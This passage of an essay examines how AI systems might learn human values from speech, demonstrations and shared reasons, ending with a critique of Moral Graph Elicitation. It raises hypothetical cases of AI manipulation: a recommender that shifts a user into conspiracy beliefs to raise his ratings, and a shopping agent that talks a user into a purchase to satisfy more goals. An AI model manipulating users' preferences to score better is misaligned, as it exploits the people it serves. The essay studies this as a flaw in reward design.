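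Advice also helped when the learner continued by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice fell 12.14 points short of the best possible total. A learner that took the advice literally fell 10.23 points short, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon fell 9.55 points short.

These results show that people can communicate a reward function in words, and that a listener learns more by considering why the speaker chose those words. However, the experimenters had taught participants what each feature was worth, so nobody had to work out what they themselves cared about. Each guide also made only one remark per tourist, the tourist could not reply, and the listeners already knew what all the words meant.

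Participants regularly gave a feature's true value even when the model predicted that they would exaggerate. In the model, a guide who cares only about the tourist's score should sometimes say "Spots are worth 2" when the true value is 1, because the higher number makes a literal listener more certain to pick a spotted mushroom. Sumers and colleagues note that a listener can draw stronger conclusions from speakers who prefer the truth. The result also suggests that people follow a norm of honesty when they choose their words, rather than considering only the effect on the listener.

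Pragmatic reasoning works for actions as well as words. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that considers why a person chose one action when another would have done the task equally well. If she knows the robot will do this, she can use her choice to signal her goal, and the robot can distinguish between goals that task performance alone wouldn't separate. This supports the claim that words and actions are signals of the same kind, though it doesn't show which works better in practice.

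### Showing against telling

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared teaching by showing with teaching by telling, using 164 pairs of teachers and learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle gained or a square lost. The most valuable circles were pink for half the pairs and yellow for the other half.

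After each round, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or played the same round while the learner watched. All the teachers could see how many points each object was worth, but only some could also see its shape and colour, as the learner could.

When teachers could see the shapes and colours, words and demonstrations worked about equally well, with average final scores of 100 and 98. When they couldn't, the average was 105 with demonstrations but 59 with words, the same as for people who played without a teacher, so words were almost no help. A teacher who can't see shapes or colours can't say "pink circles are best" and has to make remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which don't help in the next round. But that teacher can still demonstrate by collecting the valuable objects, and the learner will see that they are circles.

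The scores of 100 and 98 were similar, but people had learned different things. The researchers used the objects each learner collected in the last three rounds to estimate how much that learner valued different features, much as in IRL. Only learners whose teachers used words and could see the shapes and colours gave the combination "pink circle" its proper weight. Those who watched demonstrations learned more reliably that circles were good in general, but missed how much the colour mattered. Teachers who used words would often mention the best objects straight away and leave out other useful facts, such as that triangles were worthless.

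A later study, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the rule was. The objects were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds, each worth plus or minus one point. A simple rule might be that everything pink is good, and a more complicated one that solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. At the end, 208 learners said what they thought each kind was worth. Those taught in words got more right, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

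In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers again couldn't see the features. This badly hurt teaching with words but not teaching by demonstration. One of these teachers listed the value of every object in every round, so the task was possible, but most found it too cumbersome.

Demonstrators seldom behaved like the ideal teacher in CIRL, who gives up some reward to make a lesson clearer. In 75% of the demonstrations in the second experiment, the teacher got the highest score available. With the harder rule, these teachers found the game easy, but their learners found it hard because they had to work out the rule from the examples. When teaching with words, the teacher does more of the work, deciding what the learner is missing and how to express it.

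People already share a language when they play such games, which might explain why words work so well. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. The teacher network sent either two examples of good choices or a string of up to ten arbitrary symbols, whose meanings the pair had to develop during training. Examples worked better in new situations when there were three colours and three shapes, but symbols became the better method as the numbers rose to six of each.

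Symbols also worked better than examples when the teacher had little experience. When the networks had trained on only 5% of the possible sets of values, students that learned from examples did no better than chance, while those that received symbols still did well above chance. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages. These couldn't specify the exact values in every case, so they must have expressed generalisations, roughly "these colours are good and those are bad". This suggests that language is good for teaching complicated things partly because a short message can express a generalisation, not only because people already share so many words.

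The values people want to pass on are usually more like the harder rules. Whether a blunt remark is tactless depends on who makes it, who hears it and what has just happened, and a learner might need many examples to separate these factors. So the experiments support using words to teach values, but only if the teacher and the learner can pick out the same features. They also tested only rules about coloured shapes. Sumers and colleagues note in the later study that people still rely heavily on demonstration for physical skills such as dance, even when they have large specialist vocabularies.

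### Using words and acts together

Based on the 2020 experiment, Sumers and colleagues suggested starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used each to clarify the other. In their example, a person guides a robot arm around a laptop on its way to deliver a mug of coffee and says, "Stay away." The person doesn't say what to stay away from. The path alone might mean that the arm should avoid the laptop, keep close to the person or move in curves.

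Their method first gives a language model the words, the path and the shortest path between the same two points. The model looks for an instruction that would explain the detour, such as "Stay away from the laptop." A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the researchers add random noise to the other numbers and penalise the reward function whenever its output changes, so it learns to ignore them. In simulation and on a real arm, the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that also used language, while using as little as about a fifth of the data.

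Putting a person's preference into words can help an agent act on it, even when the person says nothing. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested agents that had to work out a person's preferences from demonstrations in a simulated home. An agent that first stated the preference in words and then acted on it matched what the person wanted more reliably than one that imitated the demonstrations directly. The tests supplied the relevant demonstrations, so the agent didn't have to find them in a long record of someone's behaviour.

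### When talk changes what someone wants

In all these models, a speaker already has a reward function and her words help the listener discover it. People also talk to change one another's minds, and sometimes they change their own in the process. Someone who says "You shouldn't tease him, it's cruel" reveals something about what she wants, but she also gives the hearer a reason to consider. A model that infers rewards from words captures what she reveals, but not what happens if the hearer is persuaded.

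A defender can reply that much of this is a change of belief. Suppose a colleague tells the office worker that coffee is bad for her heart, and she gives it up. She may have cared about her health all along, in which case her reward function stays the same and she has only learned more about what coffee does. The same reply covers many ordinary arguments, including the case of coffee for the boss, where the worker would stop if she found out that the boss preferred tea.

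The fixed-reward model is harder to apply to someone who never cared about the suffering of animals and comes to care through an argument. A defender of the model could say that this person always wanted to do what was right and has learned more about what that is. But then the person's fixed reward function contains the concept "right", and the argument was about how to apply it. The model would need an account of how people settle such questions, which it lacks.

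Researchers in this tradition have themselves examined what happens when rewards change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Russell and Dragan, replaces the fixed reward function with one that can differ at each step and that the AI system's actions can influence. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore this and order fast food. Both requests are good evidence of what she wanted when she made them, but they don't settle which one the assistant should follow.

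In another example, a recommender system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob would rate conspiracy content at −100, but after the system has changed him, he would rate it at 100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as they come in, showing him this content loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in each later one, so over three or more rounds it does best by converting him. A system that always uses Bob's initial ratings avoids this if he starts out opposed to conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, it will keep him that way.

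Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each either risked rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that, in many settings, the system could do nothing. They also point out that a different story can have the same mathematical structure as Bob's. If the system instead introduced him to difficult music, which he disliked at first and later loved, the numbers could be identical, but most people would see the influence as harmless or even good. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether Bob had good grounds for it, and the reward functions don't record either.

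Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), again including Hadfield-Menell, offer the most direct reply from defenders of this approach in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They concede that games like CIRL assume fixed preferences from a set the designer specifies beforehand, and that this fails in open conversation. They replace the fixed reward parameters with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on "vanilla cake for 12" and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a question.

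The agent uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the conversation so far. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. A set earns two points for each win, and the agent estimates how likely the set is by dividing its winning points by its total points. The agent acts on the most likely sets and can ask about the others. Ma and colleagues tested the agent on grocery shopping, household tasks and coding, and found that it matched what simulated users wanted better than agents that didn't track goals explicitly. People can also read the list of goals, which partly answers the Meaning Alignment Institute's complaint that reward functions are opaque.

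Although this works well for people who discover what they want as they talk, it doesn't account for the difference between Bob's two stories. The agent tracks changes in the user's goals, but its reward is the number of current goals it satisfies, regardless of why the user adopted them. Because its own remarks can influence those goals, a shopping agent could raise its score by talking the user into a cake that needs only what the shop has in stock.

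## The philosophical case that reasons are shared

Bob's ratings could rise in the same way whether a recommender system drew him into conspiracy theories or into difficult music. To tell the two changes apart, someone would have to ask Bob why he now thinks well of something he used to dislike, and judge whether his reasons are good. Several philosophers think such questions are part of what it is to hold a value. If they are right, a complete record of people's choices would not fully capture their values.

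The argument has four steps. First, to value something, rather than merely want it, is to think there are reasons for it. Second, other people can ask for those reasons and challenge them. Third, people state their reasons in concepts, such as "cruel" and "fair", that have shared standards of use, so a speaker can misapply them. Fourth, people therefore settle what is good partly by arguing in public, and copying one another's behaviour can't replace that argument. No single philosopher defends the argument in exactly this form, and one can accept some of the steps without the rest.

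A quarrel between two friends, Ruth and Tom, will serve as an example. Their friend Leo has spent four years writing a novel. At a dinner with six other guests, he asks Tom what he thought of it, and Tom says it isn't good enough to publish. On the way home, Ruth tells Tom he was cruel, and Tom replies that he was honest.

### Wanting and valuing

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, borrows Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires simply arise in a person, like a sudden craving for salt. Others exist because the person sees something good in what she desires, and she can give reasons for them.

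Nagel thought that someone's desire to climb Kilimanjaro could give that person a reason to climb it without giving anyone else a reason to help. Korsgaard answers that climbers don't usually think a climb is worthwhile just because they want to make it. A climber who is asked why she climbs may mention the wider views, the struggle with the elements or the challenge of overcoming fear. People who have never climbed can see the point of these. Someone who says "I just want to" hasn't given his reason, though he may have one that he can't put into words.

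Korsgaard also imagines wanting to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class has to read. Her ambition makes sense only if she thinks a good book on Kant would be worth having, and not just as a means of getting onto reading lists. She also wants to write it herself, and that part of the ambition is hers alone, but it gives her no reason to stop a rival from writing a good one. By contrast, someone who wants a statue of himself on campus after his death may want it only out of vanity. Korsgaard suggests that such a wish may not give even him a reason to act.

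Reasons can be much simpler than this. Korsgaard thinks it sensible to say that chocolate is good because people like it. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* describes her wider view, in which valuing a particular goal involves committing oneself to it. The paper also discusses critics who see problems in this reliance on commitment. One obvious worry is that people also commit themselves to worthless things, so a commitment needs some check beyond the person who makes it.

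Tom gives Ruth a reason she can examine. He says that Leo is about to give up his job to write full time and needed to know. If he had told her that he just felt like saying it, he would have explained his remark without defending it.

### Asking for reasons

Sellars, in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, wrote about knowledge rather than value. In his view, saying that someone knows something does more than describe her state of mind, because it also places her claim in "the logical space of reasons", where she must be able to justify what she says. A parrot could learn to say "red" whenever it saw something red, but a child who says "red" can also work out that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and can answer someone who asks how she knows.

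Robert Brandom extended this idea into an account of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. He points out that we can ask whether a speaker was entitled to an assertion as well as whether it was true. If Tom read only two chapters of Leo's novel, he wasn't entitled to say that it isn't good enough to publish, even if he was right. He was entitled to say so if he read it twice with care, even if a publisher later proves him wrong.

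Brandom also holds that logical words such as "if" let people say that an inference is a good one, when otherwise they could accept it only by making it. Suppose the remark hurt Leo and was of no use to him, and Ruth concludes that it was cruel. Tom asks why, and she says, "If a remark hurts someone and he can't do anything with it, it's cruel." Tom can now object that a doctor who tells a patient there is no treatment may hurt him and give him nothing he can use, but isn't cruel. Ruth might then add the condition that the speaker had no need to make the remark. Someone who had only watched Ruth wince at blunt remarks would know some of her conclusions, but would have had no inference to correct.

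*Games and Workshops* (2010) argues that Brandom's comparison with a game is incoherent, and that the norms of language are more like those for using tools in a workshop. The rules of chess define what counts as a move, whereas a chisel has a proper use because there is work to do with it. Both comparisons allow for correct and incorrect uses of language, but the workshop comparison also raises the question of what people need shared reasons for.

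### Why people would need common standards

Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, gives a speculative evolutionary answer that he had developed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Humans have strong social emotions, such as resentment and guilt, that prompt them to act, and they use language to govern these emotions. In his example, a man resents someone for taking a piece of cake he wanted. He may reflect that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and his resentment may fade. If it doesn't and he complains, the others may correct him. People who couldn't adjust their resentment in this way would often have fared worse in their dealings with others.

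On Gibbard's account, to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. He compares this judgement to a plan for what to feel. People can't choose their feelings as they choose their actions, but feelings respond to such judgements to some extent. So when Ruth and Tom argue about the word "cruel", they are also working out whether Leo should resent the remark and whether Tom should feel guilty about it. If Leo goes on resenting it while Tom feels he did Leo a favour, their friendship is in trouble, and agreement either way would help. *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010), a reader's notes on the 1990 book, gives Gibbard's definition of a norm as a precept encoded in language, and connects people's capacity to follow norms with problems of planning and coordination.

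Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, shows in more detail how people might develop ethical concepts. He imagines a society called Erewhon, whose members use language only to report facts, such as whether the berries are ripe or the hunting looks good. They have no ethical concepts, but each needs to rely on others and have others rely on them.

Pettit distinguishes three ways of telling others what we think or intend: reporting, avowing and pledging. They differ in which excuses remain if our behaviour doesn't match our words. Suppose Tom tells Leo, "I seem to believe your novel is good", and then advises a publisher against it. Because he only reported his belief, he could say that he had misread his own mind or that he had since changed it. If he had avowed the belief by saying "Your novel is good", he could still say that he had changed his mind, but not that he had misread it. If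 he pledges to come to Leo's reading on Friday and doesn't, he can use neither excuse, though a broken leg would still excuse him. People give up these excuses to make their words more credible. In doing so, they stake their reputations on living up to what they say.

The Erewhonians also speak for one another. When one of them says, "The hunt is on", and nobody objects, the others can't later claim that he got their wishes wrong. Pettit calls this co-avowal, and argues that useful conversation depends on it. It works only if people respond to the same considerations in much the same way. Over time, he thinks, they would develop common standards of what is desirable and hold one another to them. *The birth of ethics* (2018), the book based on his lectures, describes this development as more or less inevitable, although nobody plans it.

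Pettit's account leaves considerable room for imitation. Truth-telling becomes a norm in Erewhon before anyone has ethical concepts, because almost everyone tells the truth, expects others to think well of them for it, and does it partly for that reason. They may not be able to state the rule. A newcomer could learn such a norm by copying others and noticing whom they shun. Shared reasons become important only later, when people begin to hold one another responsible and have to say what for.

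The story is deliberately unhistorical. Pettit's Erewhonians are adults of roughly equal power who mostly pursue their own interests, which he admits is unrealistic for a species that must always have put great effort into raising children and relied on inherited customs. He wants to show that ordinary creatures could have developed ethical concepts without anything mysterious happening. The story makes shared reasons less puzzling, but it isn't evidence of how real people acquire their values.

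### Justifying an act to the people it affects

T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas make justification to others the test of right and wrong. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Tom might propose that people should always say what they think of a friend's work when he asks, whoever is listening. Leo could reasonably reject this principle because it exposes him to humiliation when he could learn the same thing in private the next day. He could also reject a principle that friends should never say anything unwelcome, because he is about to give up his salary and may need the warning. A principle of giving bad news truthfully but in private would avoid both objections.

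Ruth could run this test alone in her head, but Habermas thinks she shouldn't rely on that, because people misjudge one another's interests. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a discussion, and finding out whether they could takes real discussion. Leo might say, for example, that the guests didn't bother him, and that Tom hurt him by not mentioning the one chapter he had liked. Gibbard (2008) asks how people might live together on terms that none of them could reasonably reject, which is very close to Scanlon's question.

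Korsgaard argues that talking to someone differs morally from other ways of changing what happens. Nagel had wondered how there could be a reason not to twist someone's arm that isn't equally a reason to stop other people from twisting it. Korsgaard replies that he overlooks the difference between talking a person out of an act and using force or tricks to prevent it. She says this difference is all-important if morality is about how people relate to one another, though the two are just different methods of getting the same result if only the outcome matters.

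Korsgaard illustrates the point with a case from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Suppose the oldest captive steps forward, asks Jim to shoot him and forgives him in advance. Or suppose the captives say they would rather die than ask an innocent man to kill, and beg him to go home and tell people what happened. Jim's options and the number of deaths are the same in both versions, but Korsgaard thinks the captives' words affect what he would be doing to them. He would have the volunteer's consent to shoot him, but if he shot one of the captives who refused, he would be overruling them, even though he would save lives. Consent can give Jim a permission he didn't have before, so the captives' words are more than evidence of their preferences.

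### What the friends can change by arguing

Suppose that, instead of arguing with Ruth, Tom studied a thousand blunt remarks, each labelled either "cruel" or "honest". He might become very good at predicting the labels and still think that he had to choose between them. Ruth can point out that his remark to Leo was both honest and cruel. Once Tom sees this, he can no longer defend himself just by proving that he told the truth, and they can discuss whether Leo's need to know justified hurting him in front of the others.

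Tom might notice from the examples that people use "cruel" more often when there is an audience. Ruth can tell him that the audience matters because public shame did nothing to help Leo improve the book. This reason also applies to an email copied to six people, even though there is no dinner and there are no guests. It wouldn't apply to a writers' group in which everyone had asked for public criticism. A good learner might reach the same rule from enough well-chosen examples, but someone would have to choose them with the reason already in mind.

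Reasons can also lead someone to reject the examples they learned from. Perhaps Tom learned to talk about books from a teacher who savaged students' work in class and called it honesty. More examples from that class would only reinforce Tom's habit. But if Ruth persuades him that humiliation taught the students nothing, he can conclude that the teacher was cruel too. He couldn't reach that conclusion if his only standard was to match the teacher's behaviour.

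Tom may also come to disown what he did. Pettit describes a gambler who knows that a run of blacks doesn't make red more likely, but feels sure in the excitement of the casino that red is due. Afterwards, the gambler stands by his original belief and treats the excitement as a disruption, rather than saying that he changed his mind twice. Tom might likewise admit that he was annoyed with Leo over a cancelled trip, and that he never thought a dinner party was the place for such a verdict. A lapse and a change of values can look the same to an observer. Tom's admission doesn't prove which it was, but it commits him to a standard that Ruth can remind him of the next time he is annoyed.

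Reasoning can even overturn a judgement that almost everyone finds obvious. Gibbard gives an example from Richard Zeckhauser in which someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol. You decide how much you would pay to remove the only bullet, and then how much you would pay to remove one bullet if there were four. Most people would pay less in the second case, but the standard theory of rational choice implies that they should pay more.

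With four bullets in a six-chamber pistol, you have a one in three chance of surviving. You would have the same chance if you played first with three bullets and then, if you survived, with two, because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Removing one of the four bullets raises your chance to 1/2, and so does removing both bullets from the second round. Removing one of four should therefore be worth as much to you as removing both bullets from a pistol that holds only two, which is surely worth more than removing the bullet from a pistol that holds only one. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove a lone bullet. A survey would only record that preference, while this argument gives them a reason to reconsider it. Experts still dispute the theory, but Gibbard thinks that anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up some other strong intuition.

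Examples still play a large part in giving reasons. Tom's example of the doctor moved Ruth more than a general principle would have. He offered it as an objection to something she had said, and she could have answered that the doctor's case was different, so the example was part of an argument. The case against copying is therefore a narrow one. Someone who copies can learn a community's verdicts, perhaps very accurately, but copying alone gives her no way to find them mistaken.

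### Understanding a reason without being moved by it

Korsgaard ends her 1993 paper by claiming that the only possible reasons are ones people can share. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she rejects private reasons, which would have force only for the person who has them, and compares them to a language that only one person could understand. Many philosophers find the comparison unconvincing. A reason may have a public meaning without counting for everyone who understands it.

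Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who wants a saucer of mud, which Pettit discusses, shows the gap between understanding a reason and being moved by it. If the man can't say what attracts him to the mud, other people won't understand why he wants it. If he says that it reminds him of his mortality, they can see its appeal without wanting any themselves. Similarly, Tom could understand that he humiliated Leo and not care.

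He might even agree that the remark was cruel by every ordinary standard and still ask why he should avoid cruelty. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a general form of this problem. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that statements about what is good can be true regardless of what anyone thinks, even when communities use different evaluative concepts. The comments largely accept this, but they place the underlying difficulty in deciding how to act rather than in truth or reference. Two communities might each say true things in their own terms, and a person who understood both would still have to decide what to do.

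Korsgaard's best answer depends on the demands we make of other people, not on meaning. When Leo asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", Tom may realise that he would resent it as well as dislike it. In resenting it, he would be assuming that the other person had a reason to stop. He can't consistently expect others to respond to his humiliation while denying that he has any reason to respond to Leo's. This argument works on most people, because most people make such demands. Ruth would need another argument for someone who enjoys public criticism.

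Korsgaard also allows that shared reasons needn't extend to everyone. Some come from a common humanity, but others may come from friendships, marriages or local communities. Climbers, for example, can come to share reasons and obligations that other people lack. This makes her position easier to defend, and it is enough to support the claim that people settle what is good partly in public. Her examples give little support to the stronger claim that everybody must accept the same reasons.

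### Disputes that never end

Ruth and Tom might agree about everything that happened at the dinner and still argue about the word "cruel" for years. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts essentially contested because using them involves disputing their proper use. His examples included "art" and "democracy". If two people can agree on all the relevant facts but never on how to apply a word, one may doubt that the word has a common standard.

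Following G. E. Moore, Gibbard accepts that two people may agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree morally, though neither has misunderstood a concept or made a mistake in logic. He thinks they disagree about what to do and how to feel. This also explains why they keep arguing. If Ruth used "cruel" to mean only that she disliked the remark, Tom could agree that she disliked it, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

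Reasons also run out, because a person who keeps asking why something counts will eventually reach a consideration she accepts without further grounds, such as that suffering is bad. Gibbard calls this an intuition. He thinks nobody can plan a life without trusting some intuitions, although they conflict and need correction. Ruth may find it obvious that a friend's feelings come first, while Tom finds it just as obvious that a friend deserves the truth. Each may then have no further reason to offer that the other would accept.

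But most disputes about a thick concept are about borderline cases. Ruth and Tom would both call it cruel to mock a child's stammer for fun, and neither would call a remark cruel merely because it was in French. Without clear cases like these, they couldn't tell whether they were disagreeing about the same thing. Neither could write a rule to cover every other case, which is one reason some philosophers put practice before reasons. Argument also often settles only part of a dispute. Ruth and Tom might agree that Tom should have waited until the guests had gone, and still disagree about whether he was cruel.

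### Agreeing on a bad reason

A group can coordinate well on a bad reason, so a shared reason isn't good simply because it helps people get along. Suppose the dinner guests all believe that real writers can take public criticism. Leo wants to belong, so he agrees and thanks Tom for his candour. Nobody feels resentment or guilt, and the evening goes smoothly.

Pettit and Gibbard both avoid that conclusion. Pettit points out that retaliation for injury, or discrimination against women, can meet every condition for a social norm and still be wrong. Gibbard's account of what moral judgements are leaves room for any coherent view of what is right, so he needs further arguments to choose between such views. Coordination explains why people would discuss how to live, but not which answer they should accept.

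Scanlon and Habermas would reply that Leo's agreement doesn't count, because he gave it under social pressure. Korsgaard similarly holds that a person can't consent to an act that depends on force, coercion or deception. These conditions exclude many bad agreements, but people have to use normative concepts to apply them. If the guests deny that they pressured Leo, Ruth would have to argue with them about what counts as pressure, and no neutral test would settle the matter.

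Unequal power makes this harder, and Pettit leaves it out of Erewhon, though he acknowledges that inequality has been the rule since the rise of agriculture. *Counterfactual Genealogy and Metaethics* examines his use of the story and also considers using it in an argument that people ought to use ethical concepts like those the Erewhonians would develop. That argument would need to show that the concepts are worth having, not only that people would develop them.

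A newcomer to Leo's circle who copied the other guests would learn to criticise people in public. If she asked why they did it, they would tell her that real writers can take it. She could then point out that several good writers she knows can't, or she could accept the reason and do the same with more confidence.

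## Proposals to represent values as structured reasons

Ruth and Tom can ask each other what they mean by "cruel", but a company that trains a language model can't ask everyone the model will affect. To use people's reasons, it needs to collect them in a form that people recognise as their own and that can guide training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed such a form for the Meaning Alignment Institute and tried it with 500 Americans.

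They divide the job into getting values from people, reconciling those values into an "alignment target", and training a model on the target. Their paper covers the first two parts. Their alignment target is a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for a model to optimise, such as a short list of principles or a large set of comparisons between answers.

### Values as criteria

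The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks people use values as a language for assessing their options, in which one choice may seem noble and another drab. Klingefjord and colleagues follow him in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately. Both are criteria, but only intimacy is a value.

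This definition excludes much of what people call values. "Pro-life" is a political position, and "freedom" alone doesn't specify what to look for when choosing.

Values often seem to conflict, as honesty and tact do. Sometimes each is right for a different context. Taylor also describes people learning something when they move from one value to another that corrects a mistake or omission in the first. The philosopher Ruth Chang adds that a more comprehensive value can show when each of two others should take priority. Edelman and colleagues suggest that respect for the listener can do this for honesty and tact. Out of respect for Leo, Tom might have waited until the guests had gone and then told him the truth about his novel.

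Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas to define "wiser". A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other one, or balance it with other things that matter. People can compare two values at a time in this way without first agreeing on an ultimate principle such as maximising happiness.

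### From a slogan to a values card

Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a question that might be hard for a chatbot to answer well. The trial used three such questions. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he plays on his computer instead of doing his homework. Someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Each participant picked one question and told a chatbot interviewer built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

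The interviewer tries to find out what the participant pays attention to when making such choices. If she offers a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires and what that person would notice. After checking that the things she pays attention to matter to her for their own sake, it lists them on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

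The list makes a card more precise than a single word like "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for different kinds of honesty. The person described by the first card attends to the limits of her evidence, the second to how her words might mislead, and the third to whether what she says feels true to herself. All three would say they value honesty, but they might act differently in the same conversation.

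The paper includes the full interview with a participant who chose the abortion question. She began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She had been scared, had thought mostly about herself and hadn't fully considered the outcome. Her faith had since matured, and she now looked to the Bible for guidance. The interviewer wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

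She approved of the card as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She objected again, but eventually accepted it only for "fellow Christians."

The interview drew out experiences that a vote on abortion would not have captured, including her fear and her regret that she hadn't thought further ahead. But the card is a poor record of what she said. It includes feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she hadn't brought up, and omits the restriction to Christians, which she stated three times. The interviewer's assurance was also misleading, since the exercise was meant to combine everyone's cards into a target for a shared model.

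Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are illusory because one side is defending a slogan rather than a value. That may be true when someone is only repeating "abortion is murder". But this participant wanted people to follow the Bible partly because she believed other religions were false. The card made her value easier for a Muslim to accept by leaving out that belief, which a Muslim would reject.

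In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, but some may have approved the interviewer's wording only because it sounded reasonable. Edelman and colleagues say that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and the user accepted. They raise this as a problem with other methods, but it also applies to these interviews.

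### Deciding which value is wiser

The researchers connect the cards to show which value a model should follow in a given context. GPT-4 writes short stories about characters who move from one value to another. In a story for the homework question, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point was to give people a sense of achievement and help them grow, and that curiosity can do this better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character in each became wiser. If most agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context, such as questions about motivation. The cards and arrows make up the "moral graph".

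Participants did not rank every pair of values. They did not think a parent would become wiser by moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment, because neither value explains or balances the other. The parent would just be focusing on something else.

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning value in each context using PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. Suppose three cards each have an arrow to card A, and A has an arrow to card D. If we count arrows, A wins by three to one. PageRank instead gives every card a basic score, say 1, and at its usual setting adds 85% of the score of each card whose only arrow leads to it. A then scores 1 + 0.85 × 3, or 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. D wins, and its score is higher because people judged A wiser than the first three cards.

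Klingefjord and colleagues compare this method to hiring by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. They hoped the method would bring out expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. In the abortion scenario, they treated women who had considered or had an abortion as experts. The card these women most often produced, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

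PageRank can spread mistakes in the same way. In the example above, D won because of one arrow, and the graph from the trial had only 100 arrows for 85 values. The results therefore depend heavily on whether each story was a fair test. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing other participants equally convincing stories in which the character moves in the opposite direction. They also can't guarantee that participants used "wiser" in the intended sense rather than to mean "nicer" or "closer to what I think".

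Unlike a bare vote, the stories give participants a reason to assess. But GPT-4 supplies the reason, and participants can answer only "yes", "no" or "not sure". They have no way to point out something they think a story leaves out, whereas Tom, when he disagreed with Ruth's rule about cruelty, could offer the case of the doctor, and she could amend the rule.

### What the trial found

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. Participants whose first message was more ideological were just as likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's early report on the OpenAI-funded trial, found that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking and about 75% said they had gained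 respect for other participants.

The researchers also showed each participant their own card with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. When asked whether their value's position was fair, 89% of participants said it was. They saw only three cards, so their answers don't show whether they thought the whole graph was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as people who endorse the wiser value ahead of their own. That doesn't follow, because a participant could think the position fair and still prefer their own value.

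For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic had used the same approach to gather principles from the public for a model. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant. Participants may have rated it higher because they preferred the cards and stories, or because they enjoyed spending 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer. The researchers could have separated these explanations by interviewing the Pol.is participants too.

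Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values would carry over to new situations. Participants judged which of several cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question, and picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for that one (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise. However, they had selected the cards partly for their similarity to each participant's own card, and people might also accept a card in any setting because it is vague or agreeable.

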